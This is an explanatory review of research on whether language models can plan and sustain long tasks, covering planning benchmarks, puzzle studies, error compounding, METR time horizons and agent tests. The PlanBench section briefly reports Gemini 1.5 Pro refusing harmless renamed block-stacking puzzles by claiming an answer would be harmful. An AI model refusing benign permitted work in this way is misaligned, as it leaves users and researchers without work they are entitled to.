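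The three patients show that a good score on an intelligence test doesn't guarantee that someone can organise an afternoon. The test presents short problems one at a time, and the examiner decides when to move on. In the shopping street, the patients had to decide that for themselves. An AI system's exam results likewise don't show whether it can organise a series of tasks on its own.

But these cases don't show that anyone can be generally intelligent without planning. The patients could probably still work out a few steps in advance, as many test questions require. They had also acquired much of their intelligence before they were injured, so they can't show us whether learning requires planning. Whether they still had general intelligence depends partly on the definition. If it includes organising errands, they had lost part of it. Most people would still call them generally intelligent,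 and anyone who does can't consistently deny general intelligence to an AI system just because it loses track of similar tasks.

### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison between a person and an AI system gives both the same aids. If the person may use a notebook and a calendar, the AI system should be able to store notes and reminders. If the AI system has to work without them, so should the person. Researchers could run both versions to test what each can do in practice and what each can do without aids. Help from other people is also an aid. A student whose supervisor asks about her thesis every week has an easier job than an AI system that nobody checks on for a month.

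Time is harder to equalise. Giving both sides the same number of minutes favours a computer that can examine thousands of positions per second, while allowing both the same number of positions favours human experts, who need to examine fewer. For practical tasks, it makes most sense to give both sides the job's real deadline and report how much computing the AI system used. A test that measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person should still state how long the AI system had.

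People and models should also be equally familiar with the task. Five sessions of four-in-a-row were enough to add a move to people's planning depth, so comparing practised players with a model that has just read the rules would be unfair to the model. It would also be unfair to compare people who are new to a puzzle with a model trained on thousands of similar ones. Researchers can't give a person and a language model the same prior experience, but they can invent a game that is new to both and allow each the same number of practice rounds.

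Finally, the researchers have to judge people and AI agents by the same criterion and choose it in advance. In the thesis study, 30% of the students finished by the date they gave as their best estimate, and 33 of the 37, or 89%, finished within two semesters of the survey. A tester who applied the first criterion to an AI agent and the second to people could make the agent look far worse at planning even if it had done just as well.

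## Testing whether language models plan in puzzles

Puzzles make it easier to compare people and AI fairly, because researchers can invent new problems, state every rule in advance, choose how many steps a solution takes, and check the answer by computer. Much of the evidence on whether language models can plan therefore comes from puzzles. The results have changed quickly, and some well-known failures had more to do with counting or copying than with planning.

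### A planning problem with three blocks

Classical planning deals with problems in which the planner knows the whole situation and every action has a predictable result. Each problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

Suppose blocks A and B are on a table and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time, and a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it.

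| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is clear and on Y; Y is not clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is clear and on Y; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

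Six actions solve the problem:

1. Unstack C from A, which makes A clear.
2. Put down C, which leaves all three blocks on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C, which achieves half the goal.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B, which completes the tower.

The best first step is to take C off A, even though this achieves neither part of the goal. Putting B on C first would achieve half the goal in two actions, but it would leave A at the bottom of a stack of three, and the hand would have to take B off again to reach A.

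A program called a validator can check any proposed plan. It starts from the initial state and checks the preconditions of the first action. If they hold, it applies the action's effects and moves on to the next action. It accepts the plan if every action was possible and the final state satisfies the goal. It would reject a plan that began with "Pick up A", since C is on top of A. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because the validator follows a single path, while a search may have to consider many arrangements of the blocks. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501, and ten have almost 59 million.

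### Early models on PlanBench

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed PlanBench in 2022 to test whether language models could solve such problems. Its most widely used part has 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. GPT-4 solved about 35%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

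The researchers also disguised the same problems by renaming the actions and relations. In this version, called Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block became "attack". No ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to try, claiming that an answer would be harmful, so its result doesn't measure its ability to plan.

Kambhampati and his colleagues concluded that these models relied on approximate retrieval, meaning that they put together something similar to plans in their training data. A planner that works from preconditions and effects isn't affected by what the actions are called. A person might find unfamiliar words harder to keep track of, but she could translate the problem back into blocks if given the key. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the key, its score rose only to 10%, which is better evidence for retrieval than the effect of renaming alone.

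The same paper tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. It was one of the first models OpenAI had trained to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The earlier disguise might have been in the training data, so the researchers also tried random strings of letters as names, and the model still solved 37.3%. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found the same pattern in package-delivery problems.

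o1-preview still had clear weaknesses. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition that no arrangement could meet. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full, and therefore wrong, plan for 54.

Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 was a different kind of system, which they called an approximate reasoner. They still recommended having a language model propose plans and a validator check them, because a model alone can't guarantee that its plan works. That is good engineering advice, but it doesn't show that the model can't plan, since people can't guarantee their plans either.

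### Results for newer models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is the most thorough recent test. It now includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026. The researchers generated 360 new problems in eight domains, such as running a lift, delivering packages and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest problem had 477 blocks, and some problems needed more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while the conventional planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem. A validator checked every plan the models produced.

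| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Scorpion Maidu, one of the best specialised programs, which won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition. But Gemini used far more computing power, and its results varied by type of problem. It solved every problem about collecting spanners, but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

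Retrieving plans for problems it recognised behind the random names can't be the main reason for Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains, including the blocks. If recognition explained its success, random names should have lowered its total much more in the four domains it never recognised. Instead, its total fell 5% in those domains, from 141 to 134, and 7% in the domains it recognised, from 104 to 97.

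Corrêa and colleagues report that the model often solved block problems by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This method can waste moves, but it always works, so the model didn't necessarily search through possible futures. A person who used it would probably be said to be planning, since she would have to see why unstacking the blocks first helps. But it requires much less looking ahead than finding the shortest plan, which conventional planners still do far better than the model.

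Other results for 2026 models are less consistent. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems without tools, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 33%. Across four PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be so much worse at planning than GPT-5-mini. A setting that made it reason less before answering could explain the result, so the 33% is weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do.

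### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini four puzzles and made each puzzle gradually larger. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their success rate fell to almost zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more.

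The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1=2^n-1$$

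Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with 15. The model had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong.

A collapse on this puzzle could mean that the model ran out of space, couldn't find a method, or had a correct method but made an error in carrying it out. Critics suspected that the models ran out of space. The models could write about 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 15 discs takes over 300,000, so no model could have given it. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped all tests with more than 12 discs. Even 12 may be too many, because the instructions required complete lists of moves in the reasoning as well as in the answer. Writing the 4,095 moves for 12 discs twice would take about 82,000 tokens.

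But lack of space can't explain the whole collapse. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which take only 127 or 255 moves. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Models normally pick each token partly by chance, so the researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 without this randomness, and it still collapsed at eight discs.

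Another of their experiments suggests that planning was not the problem. They gave the models the full procedure for solving the puzzle, so that the models only had to carry it out, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. If they had failed because they couldn't find a plan, the procedure should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues rightly call this a weakness in following exact steps, which is a failure of execution. A person who knew the procedure might also make a mistake in 255 moves if she could only write them down and never see the pegs.

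A different problem affected the river-crossing puzzle, in which several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the experiments included cases with no solution. A boat for three people can't get six or more pairs across under these rules, so a model that correctly answered "impossible" would have counted as a failure. The revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

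The smaller river crossings are the strongest remaining evidence for Shojaee and colleagues' case. Three pairs can cross in a boat for two in only 11 moves, yet most of the models failed. Lack of space or accumulated slips can't explain this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out the 31 moves for the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger river crossings during training. But the three-pair puzzle is an old one, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives. Perhaps the models didn't recognise it with actors and agents, much as earlier models struggled with renamed blocks. Either way, these models from early 2025 were bad at a short problem that does need planning.

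Critics also asked why the models couldn't use tools, since a few lines of code can print all 32,767 moves for 15 discs. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows the solution and wants to see whether they understand the method. That is a fair reason to ban tools, but writing out thousands of moves is a poor test of understanding. A few short puzzles with unfamiliar rules would test it better.

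Newer models also do better at the original task. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues on a range of Tower of Hanoi problems, GPT-5-mini solved 73% without tools, even though it had to use the fewest possible moves.

### Pushing one box down a corridor

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. It is hard because the player can't pull boxes, so one bad push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes this difficulty by using straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player solves each puzzle by moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

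Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on corridors of 5 to 100 squares. Performance declined once a solution took more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely on the longest corridors. The researchers suggest that this reflects "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

The researchers think the models mainly miscounted the squares, and that small counting errors compounded over a long corridor. An answer with one move too many counted as a complete failure. Such a corridor offers no choice of route, so a model that answers "right" 61 times instead of 60 hasn't planned badly.

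In the test with planning tools, GPT-5-mini described the corridor in a formal language, and a conventional planner used that description to look for a solution. This helped only modestly. The description contained invalid code in only seven of 320 attempts. More often, it was valid but described the wrong corridor, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle, an error that a better planner could not have prevented.

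Monti and colleagues also found that the models wrote more reasoning as the corridors got longer. The drop in effort in the Apple tests may therefore depend on the model or the puzzle.

Other models count better. When La Malfa and colleagues tested models without tools on corridors of 90 to 100 squares, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 78% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 76%, compared with about 13% for GPT-5-mini in the original study. Since some language models don't have this limit, it can't be fundamental to language models.

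### Scoring one step at a time

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that step-by-step reasoning isn't planning at all. It describes a reasoning model as a system that scores each possible next action and takes the best one. In the three-block problem, if such a system scored actions by how much of the goal they achieved, it would put B on C straight away and have to undo that move later.

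They prove that this way of choosing can go wrong by any amount:

- Suppose the score ranks action $a$ above action $b$.
- Imagine an environment in which $a$ leads to a state where nothing more can be gained, and $b$ leads to a state where the next action earns a reward of $M$.
- The system takes $a$ and gets 0, while the best choice would have earned $M$.
- Since $M$ can be as large as we like, so can the loss.

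Keeping several promising options open doesn't solve the problem, because the environment can contain so many attractive dead ends that the good option isn't among those kept. But a planner that looks one step past $a$ and $b$ finds the reward and chooses correctly.

The proof is valid, but it depends on fixing the score first and then choosing an environment where that score fails. A score that already reflected later consequences would rank $b$ first in that environment. The proof doesn't show whether training gives language models such scores, so that has to be tested empirically.

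Looking ahead a fixed distance has the same weakness, as Wang and colleagues show in an appendix. If a task lasts $H$ steps and a planner counts only the rewards of the next $k$, an environment can place each reward just out of view, so that the planner misses at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 21-step task, a planner that looks three steps ahead could miss five of the largest rewards. People who plan only a few steps ahead would fall into the same trap, so this can't be what separates planners from non-planners.

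To help models avoid such traps, Wang and colleagues built FLARE, short for "future-aware lookahead with reward estimation". Before each action, FLARE does the following:

- A language model suggests a few possible actions.
- FLARE simulates what could follow from them, by default three steps ahead.
- A language model compares these possible futures and scores each one as a whole.
- FLARE passes each score back to the earlier actions that led to that future.
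- It takes the first action with the best average score, then starts again from the new state.

It can't simulate everything, so it chooses which action $a$ to explore in state $s$ by picking the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the futures that $a$ has led to so far, $N(s)$ is how often the simulations have visited the state, and $N(s,a)$ is how often they have tried $a$ there. The first term is higher for actions that have turned out well, the second is higher for actions FLARE has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two.

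In most of the tests, models answered questions by following links in a database of facts. Wang and colleagues set up some questions so that the most promising first link was misleading. Models that chose one step at a time followed that link 56% of the time, compared with 18% for models using FLARE. When the researchers forced the correct first step, the methods did equally well, which is good evidence that early mistakes caused most of the difference.

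However, these tests used LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which lack the long reasoning training that newer models get. A model that writes out several options and rejects some before answering is no longer choosing by a single quick score. Wang and colleagues' results in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act through text commands, suggest that training can provide much of the benefit of lookahead. An agent without lookahead succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE 77.8%, while a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%. The experiments support the idea that looking ahead helps, but they don't show that a model needs a separate search program to do it.

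### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models write one token at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether a model can still take later words into account by examining Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity while it wrote rhyming couplets. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, describes the results. The researchers had expected the model to write most of a line before choosing a rhyme.

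In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit".

That alone doesn't show that the model used the rhyme to write the line, because the features might have had no effect. To test this, the researchers changed the features. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green", though this no longer rhymed. In both cases the earlier words also changed, so that the line led naturally to its new ending.

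This fits the definition of planning well, because a later target state influenced the words the model chose leading up to it. It disproves the claim that a system producing one token at a time can't plan. But the plan covered only a single line of verse, and the method relies on a simplified copy of the model to find the features. The experiment doesn't show how a model produces a valid 200-step plan, or whether it already represents the end of the plan when it starts.

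### How these tests can mislead

A model that has memorised the test problems looks better at planning than it is. The PlanBench problems have been public for years, so they could be in the training data of any model trained today. New problems and random names reduce this risk, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some domains from their structure alone.

Output limits can make a model look worse than it is. They can still matter in recent tests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its 65,536 reasoning tokens on problems with random names. Readers should check whether a model had room for both its reasoning and its answer before treating a failure as evidence about planning.

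Whether a language model passes a planning test can depend on whether it is allowed to use tools. La Malfa and colleagues let language models write a formal description of each problem and then passed it to a conventional planner. On one set of disguised delivery problems, GPT-5.4 solved 7% by itself and 100% together with the planner. But the same system lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the long Sokoban corridors from 78% to 20%.

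Mistakes in grading can look like mistakes in planning. GPT-5.4 scored only 5% on a set of trip-planning problems, but La Malfa and colleagues found that the official answers counted a travel day in both cities, while the OpenAI models they examined counted it only in the city of departure. The researchers also used a language model to grade many of the answers. When it graded the same answers three times, GPT-5.4's scores varied by about 7 percentage points on average, whereas a validator would give the same result every time.

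Finally, a new paper may describe old models. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* appeared in early 2026 but tested GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1, which date from 2024. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, one generation of OpenAI models solved 20 problems and the next solved 205. An older model's failure is still evidence about that model, but it is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a planner can cope with missing information or surprises, because in these puzzles it is given every rule and nothing unexpected happens. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, has to find out for herself that one of the burners doesn't work.

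## Judging performance on long tasks and in unfamiliar environments

A cook with a perfect plan can still ruin dinner with one mistake, and each extra step is another chance to make one. If every step carries a small risk of error, a long enough series of steps will almost certainly go wrong. Yann LeCun made this argument against language models in March 2023, at a debate on whether they need sensory grounding. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that the models write one token at a time.

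Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is

$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37$$

If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success becomes

$$0.999^{100}\approx0.90$$

The task is equally long in both cases, so the argument depends on how well the system corrects its errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the two assumptions behind the pessimistic version: the chance of success is the same at every step, and the system never repairs a mistake. If $p$ is the chance of getting a step right, the longest task the system can complete with probability $s$ is then about

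$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the task ten times as long, so the same arithmetic that makes long tasks look hopeless also predicts rapid progress once a system is nearly reliable.

Some mistakes can't be repaired. An agent can undo a change to a file, for example, but it can't take back an email it has sent. How much LeCun's argument matters therefore depends on the task as well as the system.

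### How a model's own mistakes affect it

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the sequence of words, so the model had nothing to plan.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99%, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69. The models became less accurate as the task went on, which is worse than LeCun's argument assumes.

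To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of each model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they put in, the more mistakes the models made next, which the researchers call self-conditioning. This is possibly because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake.

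Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. In another test, the researchers gave models a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words.

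These results show that the decline isn't built into language models. They are less informative about real projects, because a model can add numbers in any order and combine the subtotals, while in most projects later steps depend on earlier ones.

### A million moves without a mistake

The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested on the Tower of Hanoi began to fail at seven or eight discs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning training. For each move, MAKER does the following:

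- It tells the model the overall strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, then asks for one move and the position that results.
- It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since such answers are more often wrong.
- It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
- It passes the winning position on to a new call to the model, which makes the next move.

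If the model is right with probability $p$ on each vote, and an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes to win, the chance of completing all $s$ steps is at least

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

provided that the errors are independent. Take a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves. With a single vote per move, it has practically no chance of finishing. A lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives it 99.9%.

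Voting wouldn't help if the model got some moves wrong every time. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong in both runs. In the full puzzle, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The votes also have to come after each small step. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on the final answer to a long sum helped only slightly. When an answer takes hundreds of steps, most attempts may contain a mistake, so there may be no correct majority.

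MAKER completed a very long task even though its parts made mistakes, which is strong evidence against the claim that errors must ruin long tasks. But it isn't evidence that the model can plan such a task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, divided the task into moves, and had software keep track of the discs, so the model never had to look even one move ahead. They did this to study execution separately from the insight needed to find a strategy.

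It also helped that every move had one correct answer. If you asked ten good cooks what to serve after the soup, they might each suggest a different sensible dish, and then no dish would get three votes ahead.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody can say how many steps it takes to fix a bug in a large program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. To estimate it, METR takes these steps:

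- It collects tasks and times skilled people doing them, or estimates how long they would take.
- It has the agent attempt the tasks and records which attempts succeed.
- It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
- It finds the point where the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish its work in much less than four hours, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in that time. According to Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the original 170 tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. A computer could score all of them, and the agent didn't have to deal with other agents or tight limits on resources.

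In its first study, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. The trend doesn't seem to depend much on the exact choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the earlier margins of error.

By the spring of 2026, the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a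 person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

The 12-hour figure is more reliable than the working-week figure, which comes from press reports. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. The same article reports that models were weaker where success was hard to check and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent's time horizon alone therefore doesn't show that it can handle a week of a philosopher's or a manager's work.

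### A test of the constant-failure-rate model

Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. An agent may have the same risk of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would take. Its 50% horizon would then be like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

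This model predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% one:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx0.322$$

On its original tasks, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so the 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The table adds two earlier models. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, relays METR's figures for GPT-5.

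| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more than three times too high for Claude Opus 4.5. This may be because the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. For instance, an agent that has misunderstood the instructions may fail early, while one that has understood them may be fairly unlikely to fail later. Ord dropped the constant rate in favour of this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another analysis found that a falling risk fitted every model better.

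But the typical rate of decline in that analysis would give Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, well above 27 minutes. Ord is puzzled by this result. He also warns that the estimates for any single model are noisy, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Another possibility is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. It would complete 57.5% of the one-hour tasks and 47% of the two-hour tasks. That means 42.5% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 18% of the remaining attempts fail in the second. The failure rate falls even though the risk within each task is constant, because most attempts at hard tasks fail in the first hour and most of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks.

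*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve is not enough to determine which explanation is right. If a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the curve could result from a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or even rises during each task.

Zhao therefore looked at repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. If it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, it will succeed twice in a row on half of all tasks. If each attempt is like a coin toss, it will succeed twice in a row on only about a quarter. Comparing these rates helps separate differences between tasks from changes in risk within a task.

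None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence that risk falls during a task. For five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, results on the original tasks suggested that risk rises. But on the revised tasks, this finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. Zhao's paper is a recent preprint, and Zhao used AI tools for much of the derivation and coding but checked the results.

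This uncertainty matters most for people who need high reliability. Ord compares two curves that fit the data about equally well, and one gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the other. A published 50% horizon of several hours is therefore weak evidence of how long an agent can work with almost no risk of failure.

People's success also seems to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout each task, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks (Ord gives 6.25%, which understates the difference). The testers may have been better at repairing mistakes, but Ord points out that combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

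### Long tasks that need little planning

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so an agent's time horizon doesn't show how far ahead it can plan. Typing 500 family recipes into a database could take a week without requiring any planning ahead. A chess problem might take five minutes but depend on a move whose benefit appears only six moves later. METR's measure would still rank the recipes as much the longer task.

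*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A long-horizon task requires many decisions in sequence. A model with a long context can take in a lot of text at once. A system with long-term memory keeps information available for later steps or sessions. An agent could complete a long-horizon task with a short context if its harness kept a good summary, and a model with a very long context might retain nothing after the session ended.

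To test planning, researchers could make pairs of tasks that take people equally long, one with independent parts, like the recipes, and one where an early choice limits what is possible later. For example, a caterer must decide which dishes can share an oven before ordering the food. If longer tasks made an agent do much worse on the second kind but not the first, poor planning would be a more likely cause than accumulated slips.

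### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench*, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, tests whether an agent can keep a simple simulated vending machine business going. The agent has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and a full run can take more than 20 million tokens. Each decision is easy on its own, but the agent needs to remember what it has ordered and when the delivery is due.

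Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others got stuck in long digressions about imagined problems and rarely returned to the business. The failures didn't tend to begin when the model's context filled up, so a full context was probably not the main cause.

The digressions look like self-conditioning, in which a strange record leads to strange behaviour. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including online shopping and simulated household tasks. The models in the original vending test are now old, so we can't use their failures to estimate how often current agents would lose track of a business. The test still illustrates why persistence needs its own score, because an agent that makes sensible decisions for three months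 and then stops ordering stock hasn't necessarily become worse at working out what to do.

### How often people still step in

OpenAI has published figures on how its own researchers use coding agents. As the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents independently complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

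So in about two-thirds of the longer tasks, the agent needed help or failed. Performance also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. Most of the researchers OpenAI asked credited people with the main ideas behind its recent models.

If agents complete less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves, their 50% horizon for this work is probably no more than a few hours, far below METR's figures for the best models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's chart is misleading because real work is much messier than tasks a computer can score. This is a good reason not to use METR's horizon to predict how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

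The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because METR gives every agent a fixed set of tasks, while OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to assign. As agents improve, people may give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

OpenAI's figures also have no human comparison. A new employee with an eight-hour task would probably ask a colleague a few questions, and nobody would conclude that she couldn't pursue a goal. Researchers could give the same assignments to newly hired engineers and count how often they needed help. They could also record what kind of help the engineers and the agents needed, since someone who tells an agent where a file is supplies information, while someone who tells it that it has spent three hours solving the wrong problem does part of its reasoning for it.

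### Games without instructions

Most of the tasks so far come with a stated goal, but ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not. Each environment is a small game made of coloured squares. The player has to discover the goal, the rules and the controls by trying actions and seeing what changes, then work out what to do next. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

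People who have never seen the games can solve all of them. The foundation also uses the number of actions people take as a baseline for efficiency, so an AI system that finds the exit by trying every square gets less credit than one that works out the rule after a few moves.

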